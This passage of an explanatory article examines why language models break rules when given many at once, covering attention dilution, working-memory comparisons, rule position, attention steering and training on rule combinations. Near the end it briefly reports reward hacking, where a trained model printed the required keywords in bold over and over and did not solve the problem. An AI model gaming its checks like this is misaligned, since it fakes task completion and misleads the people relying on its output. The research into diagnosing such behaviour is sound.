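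In the proof, Alice holds one half of the list and Bob holds the other. Each also has a secret set, and they can choose their numbers so that the first number on the list belongs to a triple exactly when the two sets overlap. Mathematicians already knew that finding out whether two such sets overlap takes a lot of communication. But each attention head only computes a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her half in a few numbers and send them to Bob, who finishes the calculation. If a small layer could do triple matching, Alice and Bob could find out whether their sets overlap by exchanging fewer bits than the task requires, which is impossible.

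*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit for one layer using a different method. Sanford and colleagues also describe a kind of attention that compares three tokens at a time. A single such head can do triple matching with queries and keys of five numbers, but the number of comparisons grows with the cube of the list's length instead of its square. A list of 1,000 tokens needs a billion comparisons instead of a million. Halford's tensor products have a similar problem, since each extra variable multiplies the number of units.

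The theorem describes a different limit from Halford's. It assumes the transformer can do unlimited computation on any single token, so relating three numbers is not a limitation once they are in the same place. The difficulty is in finding three numbers that belong together when they could be anywhere in a long list. Halford's limit applies even when a person has only a few variables to consider and can see them all.

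### What more layers and written steps change

The theorem also covers only transformers with one layer, and real models have dozens. Sanford and colleagues point out that two layers with a single head can solve triple matching on the lists used in the proof. They conjecture that triple matching in general stays hard for transformers with many layers, but give only an informal argument.

Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, proved a limit for transformers with many layers on a related task. The model has to find three strings of zeros and ones, one from each of three sets, such that at every position at least one of the three has a zero. Computer scientists widely assume, but have not proved, that this takes about N³ steps for sets of N strings. Running a transformer with L layers takes about L × H × m × N² steps, so if the assumption holds,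 L × H × m must be at least roughly N.

Neither limit is tight enough to matter much for a large model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers of 96 heads with m = 128 and could read 2,048 tokens. In a single layer, m × H is 12,288, six times the number of tokens, and across all the layers the product is about 1.2 million. The theorems leave out constants, so the comparison is rough, but they don't appear to prevent even GPT-3 from matching triples.

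However, a model doesn't necessarily learn everything it can represent. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that ordinary attention did worse on triple matching than two methods that compare three items at a time, even with more layers and more training data. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters did poorly on lists of 12 when it had to answer immediately. A model with 10 million parameters could handle lists of 10,000, by a rough estimate from the theory.

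Writing out intermediate steps solved the problem. In one example from Pfau and colleagues, the list is 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the model must find three entries whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in each position. It goes through the pairs and writes down each sum, adding the digits in each position separately and dropping any tens. If a third entry completes the triple, it writes that entry's label instead of the sum. For 22 and 13 the sum is 35, and 3 + 7 and 5 + 5 are both 10, so the model writes the label for 75. At each step it only has to match one sum with one entry, and attention is good at matching pairs. People use the same method, called segmentation, to stay within their own limit.

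The small transformer also reached 100% accuracy when it produced a row of dots instead of the sums. The dots contain no information, but each one gives the model another position where it can compute something, such as the sum of a pair. It learned to do this only after training that included the written sums. So written reasoning can help both by recording results and by giving the model more positions for computation.

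Useful hints in the text have a similar effect. If two members of a triple are always next to each other, two layers are enough for a list of any length, because the first can add the neighbours and the second can match their sum with a third number. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language is usually like this, since a subject, a verb and an object tend to be close together and a model can join two of them before adding the third.

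Most lists of rules are easier still, because a model rarely has to search thousands of rules for three that interact. The theorem is therefore not a good explanation for failures with seven rules. It does show that a single step of attention handles pairs better than triples, and that extra layers or written steps can make up for this.

### Tests borrowed from memory research

Other researchers have given models tests that psychologists designed for human working memory. In the n-back test, a person sees a stream of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Kutomanov describes a study by Gong and colleagues in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, had a limit very similar to the human one, even when the instructions were reworded. In a later study, Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on the task and found that their attention became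 more spread out as n increased.

The similarity may be superficial. A person has to hold the last few letters in mind and update them each time a new one appears. A model still has the whole stream available, so its task is more to select the letter at the right distance than to remember it.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted a test of interference, which occurs when older information disrupts memory for newer information. The model reads a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger", "visual art: Pollock" and "visual art: seascape", then has to give the latest value for each category, which for visual art is "seascape". The main experiment used 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 updates.

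Each time the number of updates doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of points. Most of the models' errors were older values of the same category. With few updates, the models tended to give a value from just before the latest one, but as the updates increased, they gave much older values and eventually some that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore the earlier updates hardly helped.

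More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version in which the stream stayed the same length and only the number of categories in the question changed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. This is better evidence of a limit in the model than the REL results, because the stream didn't get longer and the score is already a per-rule rate, so multiplying per-rule success rates can't explain the fall.

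Even so, the results don't look like the product of a fixed number of slots. Llama 4 Maverick gave about two correct answers when asked for either the fewest or the most categories. If its accuracy fell in a straight line on the logarithmic scale between those points, as Wang and Sun report, it would have given about six correct answers when asked for 20 categories. With a fixed number of slots, the number of correct answers should level off at the limit rather than fall back to two. The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When all the updates for one category came before the next category began, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed.

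Wang and Sun argue that all these effects come from one limited resource. Part of their evidence is that accuracy also fell when each value was a string of several words. Accuracy was below 40% for every model when values were ten words long, and below 5% for nearly all models when they were forty words long. But a longer value also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that copied each word correctly 91% of the time would get 39% of the ten-word values right and 2% of the forty-word ones.

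Larger models resisted interference better, but the length of text a model could accept made no significant difference. Size and text length together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in resistance between 30 models. The analysis left out models that reason before answering because most of them took too long to finish the tests.

Wang and Sun compare this limit with human working memory, but think models lack an important part of it. In earlier experiments by Oberauer and Vockenberg, people's recall got worse with the first few outdated items and then levelled off. They favour the explanation that people actively break the link between a category and its old value before storing the new one. A model can't delete "Braque" from its prompt, so it has to give "seascape" more influence every time, however many older values compete with it.

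That contrast is about how performance changes as updates accumulate, not how much people can remember. Someone who can hold about four items in mind could not keep track of 46 current values without writing them down.

When a model gives an old value for the right category, it has linked the category to the wrong item, which is a failure of binding. Models that process images make comparable mistakes. They can describe complex photographs, but Campbell, Rane and colleagues found that they fail at simple tasks with several objects, such as counting. The researchers attribute many of these failures to objects sharing the same codes, which makes it hard to tell which colour goes with which shape. They compare this to how people see when they have no time to look at each object in turn.

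Earlier networks had a more basic problem with binding in text. Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, trained two networks on simple stories in which, for example, Albert and Lois never went to a restaurant. They then told the networks that Lois had gone to one and asked who tipped the waiter. Each network scored below chance on at least one test of this kind, because it relied on who usually did what in the training stories. Neither network was a transformer, and current chatbots would easily answer such a question. Binding failures in today's models tend to appear when many similar items interfere with one another.

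### Is six rules like seven digits?

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably when given more than five or six rules. That is between Cowan's four and Miller's seven for people, but the similarity doesn't by itself show that models and people have the same limit.

The figure of five or six applies only to the two best models. GPT-5.5 followed every rule at least half the time with up to six rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Of the other 13 models, seven first fell below half at two rules, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 was below half with one. If this test measured working memory, most of these models would have room for only one item.

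The choice of 50% is also arbitrary. According to the curve Vasileva fitted to all 15 models, the share of responses that follow all k rules is about

e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

which is 47% for two rules, 23% for four, 11% for six and 7.5% for seven. If we called a model reliable when it succeeds 20% of the time, the average limit would be Cowan's four. If we chose 7%, it would be Miller's seven.

A limit of about six rules can appear without any shortage of capacity. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all the rules together at least half the time as long as there are no more than six. The limit would be three rules at 80% reliability per rule, 13 at 95%, and 68 at 99%. Because these limits depend only on per-rule reliability, a person or model with unlimited memory and a 10% error rate would still seem to have a limit of six.

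That error rate depends in turn on which rules the researcher chooses. Vasileva's 36 types include some that models often fail to follow even when given no other rule, and leaving those out would raise the limit. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, could handle 37 or 38 of Kutomanov's word replacements. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit also rose when Vasileva let it produce more tokens.

The human limits count chunks or variables rather than rules. Cowan's four is the number of chunks people can keep in mind when they can't rehearse them or look at them again, and Halford's four is the number of variables they can relate in one step. "Include all of these words" counts as one rule in Vasileva's test, but a person might need several chunks to remember the list. "Use no commas" is one rule and probably one chunk, but following it requires attention throughout the text.

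The rules also stay in a model's context the whole time. When Franco and colleagues gave people puzzles with all the rules on the screen, the number of rules had no significant effect on accuracy. For a fair comparison, people would have to write texts from Vasileva's prompts with the rules in view, and be marked wrong if they broke even one. They might well manage more than seven rules with time to check their work, and fewer than four without it.

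## Is the model's attention spread over too many rules?

A rule in the prompt affects a language model's response only through attention, and the weights in each attention head must add up to one. A longer list of rules could therefore leave less weight for each, and the model might break a rule that is still available in its prompt. It is hard to show that this is why models break rules, because many studies only observe attention, and fewer change it to see what happens.

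### How attention gets diluted

An attention head turns its match scores, s, into weights with the softmax formula, the same one that turns scores into probabilities for the next token:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose the head needs one item out of n, and that item's score is higher than each of the others by d. If we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the exponential of the highest score, the item's weight becomes

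α = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵈ]

With d = 5, the needed item gets about 148 times as much weight as any other single item. But the others together can still outweigh it.

| Items | Weight on the needed item when d = 5 | d required to keep the weight at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 12.0 |

The values in the last column grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. A head that doubled all its scores would raise d from 5 to 10, which is enough for 1,000 items. Dilution happens if the scores stay the same as the list grows, but training could teach a model to spread them further apart.

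A model's attention is spread over tokens rather than rules. A model with one rule and a long document to summarise has to spread its attention over more tokens than a model with twenty short rules and nothing else to read. Dilution should therefore make rules harder to follow when the prompt is long, as well as when there are many rules. Kutomanov's word-replacement test fits this, since the length of the text mattered more than the number of rules.

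We still can't infer a model's behaviour from the formula alone. Each of a model's many heads computes its own scores. One might attend to the length limit while another attends to the ban on commas, so ten rules don't necessarily compete for the same weight. Early layers can also copy information about a rule into other tokens, so a later head could use that information without attending to the words that state the rule.

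A token's contribution also depends on its value, because an attention head uses the weights to average the tokens' values. A token with a weight of 0.13 can therefore affect the next word more than one with a weight of 0.60 if its value favours a particular word more strongly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) separates weight from value when it traces a model's word choice back to parts of the prompt.

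Some attention heads matter much more than others for a given task. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* reports that switching off selected heads can make a model perform a task without being instructed to. A measurement that averages attention over every head could easily miss the few that determine whether the model follows a rule.

### Attention in very small transformers

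Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, avoided some of these problems by studying transformers with one layer and one attention head. For each value of N, they trained 50 models on the N-back test described earlier, comparing each letter in a sequence of 24 with the one N places before it. At first the models spread their attention almost evenly over the letters seen so far, but during training it gradually settled on the letter N places back.

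Accuracy fell as N rose from 1 to 6. Gong and Zhang also measured how widely the models spread their attention, using the total entropy

H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that letter i gives to letter j. H is zero if every letter attends to just one letter, and about 55 if each spreads its attention evenly over itself and all the letters before it. It rose with N, and Gong and Zhang suggest that this spreading of attention causes the limit.

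However, a larger N doesn't add more letters that compete for attention. At the twentieth letter, the model attends over the same twenty letters whether the target is one place back or six, so dilution alone can't explain why accuracy fell. Perhaps a larger N was harder to learn from 800 training sequences, and attention stayed spread out because the model hadn't learned which position to attend to. Attention was also more spread out late in the sequence, where there were more earlier letters to compete, and that result is closer to dilution.

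Adding attention heads or a second layer removed most of the problem. Most of the larger models scored above 95% on every tested version of the task, though accuracy still fell slightly as N increased. Gong and Zhang warn against comparing such simple models directly with full language models.

### Does a rule's place in the list matter?

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. If the same is true of rules, a longer list might be harder to follow because more of its rules are in the middle.

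*Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces better recall of the beginning and better recall of the end to different causes. The researchers trained several networks to recall lists. One that processed its input strictly in order, as chatbots do, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly. Another, which could read the list in both directions, showed no advantage for the start. The advantage for recent items is consistent with training on tasks that mostly require recent information.

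In IFScale, the test with up to 500 required words, Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models included words near the start of the list more often than later ones. This bias was strongest on lists of 150 to 200 words. Kutomanov also found that rules far down a long list were followed less reliably than the first few.

Shorter lists show little sign of this. Elder and colleagues tested whether a rule's position in a list of ten affected how well five openly available models followed it, and found no consistent pattern. The models generally followed the middle rules no worse than the first or last. Elder and colleagues concluded that the growing number of middle rules didn't explain the decline they had measured.

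Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and calculated the correlation between a rule's position in the list and whether the model followed it. Across lists of 2 to 12 rules, the correlation averaged 0.029 in absolute value. Its sign also kept changing, from +0.046 with three rules to −0.073 with five. Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in rule-following.

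A correlation near zero can hide a drop in performance in the middle of a list, because the fall in the first half cancels out the rise in the second. It can also hide opposite biases, if some models favour early rules and others favour late ones. Purpura and colleagues report both biases in lists of up to 20 rules. But their score for each place averages over all lists long enough to have that place, so the score for first place includes lists with only one rule, while the score for twentieth place comes only from the longest lists. If models do worse on long lists, later places will score lower even when place makes no difference. This could make models appear to favour early rules when they don't, but it couldn't create a false preference for late ones.

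The order of the rules can matter even if no position is better on average. Vasileva cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues in which reordering the rules changed performance by up to 25%, and models did better when the hardest rules came first. Shuffling puts hard and easy rules in every position equally often, so the benefit of putting the hardest rules first could largely average out.

A rule's position therefore seems to matter in lists of a hundred or more, but it can't explain much of the decline between one rule and ten. Diluted attention could still contribute to that decline, because it could weaken every rule equally, regardless of position.

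### Recalling instructions without combining them

In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail because they lose track of what users told them earlier. They built about 1,100 conversations with tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, models had to retrieve information from earlier instructions. At the next, they had to track and reason about instructions across several turns, and at the hardest, they had to resolve conflicts between instructions.

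Models did well on the memory tasks, which measured how closely their wording matched a reference text. They had more trouble when several instructions had to work together. Larger models reasoned better but still struggled with conflicting instructions. GPT models did best on memory but were less effective when they had to keep some information private.

This looks like goal neglect in people, who can recite a rule they have just ignored, and it is good evidence that lost information isn't the whole problem. Han and colleagues go further and say that the models' attention fails to integrate related instructions, but the scores can't establish that. Repeating an instruction is easier than deciding which of two conflicting instructions should take priority, so a model could do the first and fail at the second for reasons unrelated to attention.

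### Rules that the answer already followed

Extra rules can also interfere with the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* with "self-evident" rules, which describe something the model had already done. For example, if a model correctly solved a maths problem in four sentences using an equation, they might give it the same problem again and tell it to use an equation and write four sentences. At least one correct answer follows these rules, because the model has already written it.

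One study gave 21 models problems that each had already solved, but added five rules on method, length, style, keywords and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but still solved only 96.7% of its maths problems, 92.6% of its coding problems and 85.0% of its questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini followed 90.9% of the rules on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of its coding problems, and GLM-Z1-32B solved only 38.2% of its coding problems.

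Part of this loss comes from how the test problems were chosen, not from the rules. The test includes only problems the model has already solved, and a model sometimes solves a difficult problem by luck. The score therefore starts at 100%, and almost any change to the prompt can lower it. An experiment by Qi and colleagues offers a way to estimate this effect. To check whether longer prompts caused the loss, they reworded the maths problems to be as long as the versions with rules, without changing their meaning.

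| Model | Still solved after rewording | Still solved with five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

Rewording alone lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points lost with the rules, though Qi and colleagues call this loss negligible. The rules themselves therefore seem to account for about five points of the average loss in maths. Claude's loss of 3.3 points in maths is no larger than what most models lost from rewording alone. The much larger losses in coding are harder to explain by rewording, but the researchers tested it only in maths.

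The rules are also less self-evident than they sound. A model may happen to write 143 words without difficulty, but writing exactly 143 on purpose is hard. When Qi and colleagues gave the smaller models one rule at a time, the models solved an average of 77.2% of their problems under rules about length, which did the most harm, and 85.0% under rules about structure, which did the least.

In another test, answers to maths problems had to include between 1 and 16 keywords. On average, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords, and then accuracy levelled off. If each keyword took a little more attention away from the problem, accuracy should have kept falling. The levelling off suggests that a few rules change how a model approaches a problem, and that further rules of the same kind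 change little.

Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. When the researchers read 50 failures, they found many wrong derivations, but also correct solutions that lacked a unit or were in the wrong format.

### What attention maps show

Qi and colleagues also compared attention in successful and failed answers to maths problems. For each attention head, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of its attention, then calculated the rules' share of those tokens. They divided this by the rules' share of the whole text and averaged the results over the last four layers. A score of 1 means rule tokens are as common among the most-attended tokens as in the whole text.

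Across seven models, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer. The models' attention to the rules was apparently stronger when they failed. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra attention interfered with the models' reasoning.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested each model on the same instructions twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning first. Where reasoning made the model worse at following rules, its attention to the rules was generally lower while it wrote the answer.

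The two results are compatible because models got the problem wrong in the first and broke the rules in the second. If the rules and the problem compete for attention, too much attention to one could worsen performance on the other.

But neither comparison shows that attention caused the failure. A model might attend to the rules more after its solution has gone wrong, which would explain why the gap in Qi and colleagues' results is largest near the end. Their score also rises as an answer gets longer if the heads attend to the rules as much as before, because the rules then make up a smaller share of the text. Failed answers may well be longer, which would raise their scores. In *When Thinking Fails*, the reasoning adds tokens that compete with the rules for attention, so attention to the rules could fall whether or not that does any harm.

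### Changing attention directly

A better test is to change a model's attention while keeping the prompt and the model's parameters the same. One method multiplies the attention weights on some tokens by a factor m, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* points out that this is the same as adding the logarithm of m to those tokens' scores before the softmax. In the example with 1,000 items, dividing the weights of all the other items by 100 and then rescaling would raise the needed item's weight from 0.13 to 0.94.

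The PASTA method does something similar by scaling down attention to everything except the instructions, with a standard factor of 0.01. Another method, SpotLight, adjusts attention as the model writes so that the instructions keep a target share, usually 30%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes both and compares them with its own method.

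*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method, InstABoost, which multiplies attention to the instructions by the same factor in every head. On a set of 15 tasks, it matched or outperformed both ordinary prompting and other steering methods. Because the method changes only attention, this result is good evidence that instructions sometimes have too little influence.

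The same paper warns that some earlier methods can make a model's writing worse by focusing it too much on the instructions, and *Enhancing Instruction Following* tests whether checking the output's plausibility can prevent this. Qi and colleagues suggested that too much attention to rules can do harm, but their comparison couldn't establish it. These effects of changing attention support their suggestion.

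However, these methods mostly test whether instructions compete with the rest of the text. In the attention explanation for long lists, rules compete with one another. If ten rules share 10% of a head's attention equally, each gets 1%. Raising the total to 30% gives each rule 3%, but twenty rules would get only 1.5% each. The boost helps every rule without changing how they divide the total. If thinly spread attention explains the decline, the boost should help more on long lists than on short ones. IFEval, one of the tests in *Enhancing Instruction Following*, is a poor test of this because its prompts have at most three rules.

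### Suppressing instructions that don't apply yet

In *Attend to the Active* (ICLR 2026), Lv, Qin and colleagues changed how a model divides attention among its instructions. They studied prompts with several sub-tasks, only one of which applies at a time. For example, the model might have to summarise a report, then translate the summary, then list the people it mentions, or follow one instruction for complaints and another for refund requests. While the model writes the summary, the instruction to translate is irrelevant, but the model can still attend to it.

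Their method, ATA, first works out how the sub-tasks fit together, then changes attention in three steps:

1. It blocks attention between the sub-tasks, so that the model doesn't blend their meanings as it reads the prompt.
2. At each step of writing, it identifies the active sub-task as the one receiving the most attention. It changes to another only if the attention clearly favours one and the prompt's structure allows the change.
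3. It suppresses attention to the sub-tasks that aren't active.

The model's parameters stay the same. According to Vasileva, accuracy fell from 60% to 48% as the number of sub-tasks grew, and ATA recovered 6 to 10 points. Lv and colleagues found that both kinds of blocking contributed to the gain, and that the method still worked when it identified the structure imperfectly. It also worked on larger models and on nested sub-tasks.

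*Attend to the Active* provides the strongest evidence here that instructions can interfere with one another through attention, because it shows that models do better when they can't attend to irrelevant sub-tasks. Attention maps show only that models do attend to them. The improvement resembles Duncan's finding that people neglect a rule more often if they have learned another one that never applies.

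The result doesn't carry over easily to rules that all apply at once. ATA can suppress the instruction to translate because that instruction should have no influence yet. In the thank-you note, the ban on commas, the three-sentence limit and the required word "tomatoes" all apply together, so suppressing any one of them would make the model more likely to break it. The gain alone also doesn't show that distraction caused the whole 12-point decline. If ATA helped just as much with two sub-tasks as with many, it would raise accuracy but leave the decline just as steep.

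Prompts with conflicting instructions are closer to the case of many simultaneous rules. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* examines prompts in which a user's instruction contradicts the developer's, which should take priority. In one typical failure, the model's attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. Researchers can boost attention to one instruction and suppress attention to the other to see which the model follows. But changing the attention weights doesn't change the value vectors, so the boosted instruction may still have too little effect. The comparison is also imperfect because a model given compatible rules should follow all of them, rather than let one override another.

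Researchers could test dilution directly by increasing the model's attention to one rule in a list of ten compatible rules, then checking whether the model follows that rule more often and the other nine less often. If it follows the other nine no less often, the rules are probably not competing for a limited amount of attention. Researchers could repeat the test with longer lists to see whether the competition gets worse.

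Training can also change attention. *Don't Forget the Enjoin* reports that adjusting only the attention heads most sensitive to conflicts makes models better at following the developer's instructions. *MulDimIF* (2026) trained models on prompts with many kinds of rule and traced most of the improvement to changes in the parts of the network that compute attention. A model may therefore divide its attention badly because it had too little practice with such prompts in training.

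## Do models fail because training rarely combines many rules?

A model can practise each kind of rule thousands of times in training and still meet most combinations of them for the first time when someone uses it. The number of different sets of k rules that we can draw from n types is

C(n, k) = n! / [k!(n − k)!]

IFEval has 25 types of rule. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) adds another 29 for training, for a total of 54.

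| Rules in the set | Sets from 25 types | Sets from 54 types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 1,431 |
| 5 | 53,130 | 3,162,510 |
| 10 | 3,268,760 | about 24 billion |

Pyatkin and colleagues used about 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts in most of their experiments. Even if each of 100,000 prompts combined a different set of ten of the 25 rule types, they would cover only about 3% of the possible sets. Many rules also have settings, such as the number of sentences, which multiply the possibilities. To follow ten rules at once, a model must therefore usually generalise from other sets, often smaller ones.

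How much this matters depends on what a model has to learn from each set. If those 100,000 prompts used random sets of ten, each pair of rules would appear together about 15,000 times, and each group of five about 470 times. If rules interfere only in pairs, as JSON and a short title do, the model would see many examples of every conflict. Unseen sets are a bigger problem if long lists require methods that short ones don't, such as planning the length of every sentence before writing the first.

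Published training sets contain far fewer rules per prompt than this. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *RECAST* that most have three to five. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) used one to five, and Pyatkin and colleagues used one to six.

One reason training rarely combines many rules is that good examples are hard to get. When Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five models to prompts with up to five rules, the best model followed every rule only 26% of the time. Of the answers that followed every rule, 54% were to prompts with one rule and only 2% were to prompts with five. Training only on correct answers therefore tends to exclude the examples with many rules. The leading AI companies may have found a way to avoid this, but they don't publish their training data.

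### Practice with two or three skills at once

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues ran an early test of whether training on small combinations of skills helps models with larger ones, in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024). They used Skill-Mix, a test in which a model writes a short text on a given topic that shows k language skills, such as metaphor or red herring. When k is two or more, the text can have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least two skills have to share a sentence.

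OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. About 4,100 of these showed one skill, 6,300 showed two and 3,600 showed three. The 53 skills used can form 23,426 sets of three, so the training texts covered at most 15% of those sets.

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on different parts of this collection, then tested it on random combinations from the full list of 101 skills. The table shows how often its texts earned full marks.

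| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill | 88% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 96% | 51% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

Practice with single skills nearly doubled the model's success with one skill, but hardly helped it combine them. If errors on each skill were independent, an 88% success rate per skill would have earned full marks for 77% of the two-skill texts, but only 27% received them. Practice with combinations of two and three skills then improved the model's performance with four and five, which it had never seen in training.

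The share of texts with full marks, like an all-rules rate, falls partly because the chances of getting each part right are multiplied together. The average share of skills shown is therefore a better measure of the decline. This average fell from 88% with one skill to 33% with five after training on single skills, but only from 96% to 62% after training on combinations of up to three. Training on small combinations therefore raised the scores and made the decline less steep. Part of this improvement may have come from keeping to the length limit more often, because a text that was too long, off topic or incoherent got no credit for any of its skills.

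Training on one or two skills raised success with three skills from 2% to 17%, but left success with four at 1%. In a second model, Mistral 7B, success with three skills rose from 6% to 20% after practice with single skills alone, so it is less clear that practice at combining skills made the difference in that model.

Zhao and colleagues checked several other explanations. A training set of 8,000 texts that included some with three skills worked better than about 10,000 texts with one or two, so the amount of data can't explain the result. GPT-4 had both written the training texts and graded the tests, but grades from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed a similar pattern. The model also got better at combining skills it had seen only one at a time. The training texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones, yet success at combining three skills from areas such as logic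 and common sense rose from 4% to 37%. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general ability to combine skills.

### Later tests of combination

More recent studies have mostly used reinforcement learning on problems with several steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

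Models may need some practice combining skills before reinforcement learning can extend that ability. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had first seen two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had learned only the separate parts gained nothing from the same training. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. The question isn't settled, because *Select and Improve* also cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

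In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on series of operations. Training on series helped with both kinds of task, but training on single operations didn't reliably help with series. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, but because a series contains several operations, the models trained on series also got more practice with each operation.

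That extra practice can't explain how models did on the hardest task, which required working through separate branches and then merging the results. Models were nearly perfect at single operations however they had trained, but those that had practised only single operations soon fell to almost zero on the full task. Those that had practised the full task did much better, although they too got sharply worse as the problems grew.

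The structure of a combination can matter as well as its size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number using arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with new structures. But they still had trouble with some structures that were no deeper than the ones they could manage.

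In most of these tasks, a model can finish one part before starting the next. But in a note that must be exactly 50 words and follow ten rules, many of the rules interact. Skill-Mix is closer to the note, so it is better evidence about rule-following, even though it tested old models.

### Unfamiliar rules and longer lists

Pyatkin and colleagues also made a test called IFBench, with 58 types of rule that don't appear in IFEval. Many leading models score above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. But the new rules are also harder. One requires two statements for every question, which would be somewhat difficult even for a model trained on it.

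The researchers then trained models by reinforcement learning, using verifiers to check whether outputs followed the rules. An intermediate version of the model Tülu 3 8B improved from 81% to 92% on IFEval and from 26% to 45% on IFBench, although its training included none of IFBench's rule types. *VerIF* (2025) also found that training on five broad types of rule improved compliance with other types.

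To test whether training on combinations helps, Pyatkin and colleagues varied the maximum number of rules per training prompt from one to six. Models trained on up to five or six rules did better than those trained on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three rules and IFBench's have at most two. But prompts with more rules also give a model more practice with each rule, which could explain the improvement. The experiment also can't show whether models generalise to more rules than they trained on, which is what the coverage problem requires.

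Even a familiar rule can be hard to follow when its setting is unfamiliar. When the researchers trained a model on settings outside the test's range, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40, it did worse than models trained on the test's range or a wider one.

Some of the improvement came with worse performance on the task itself. One trained model answered a maths problem by printing the required words in bold over and over, without solving it. Tülu's score on a general test of chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When the researchers also rewarded the overall quality of the answer, the chat score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, about four points above where it started. The two training runs differed in other ways too, but much of the original gain may have come from putting the rules before the task. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction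 Following* (2026), answers from a corrected training method won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons with answers from the original method and lost 222.

### Training on more than ten rules

To get around the shortage of good examples, Guo and colleagues started with existing answers, identified rules that each answer already followed, and added those rules to the instructions. Four models then wrote new answers to the longer instructions, and the same models voted for the best. The resulting dataset, RECAST-30K, has 29,939 examples with an average of 13.4 rules each, and cost about $175 to make.

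The researchers trained two small models on either RECAST-30K or the data they built it from, then trained some of the resulting models further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model followed every rule. The last column uses all the rules available for each prompt, at least 15.

| Model and training | 5 rules | 10 rules | 15 rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
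| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST and reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original data | 19.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, RECAST | 14.5% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
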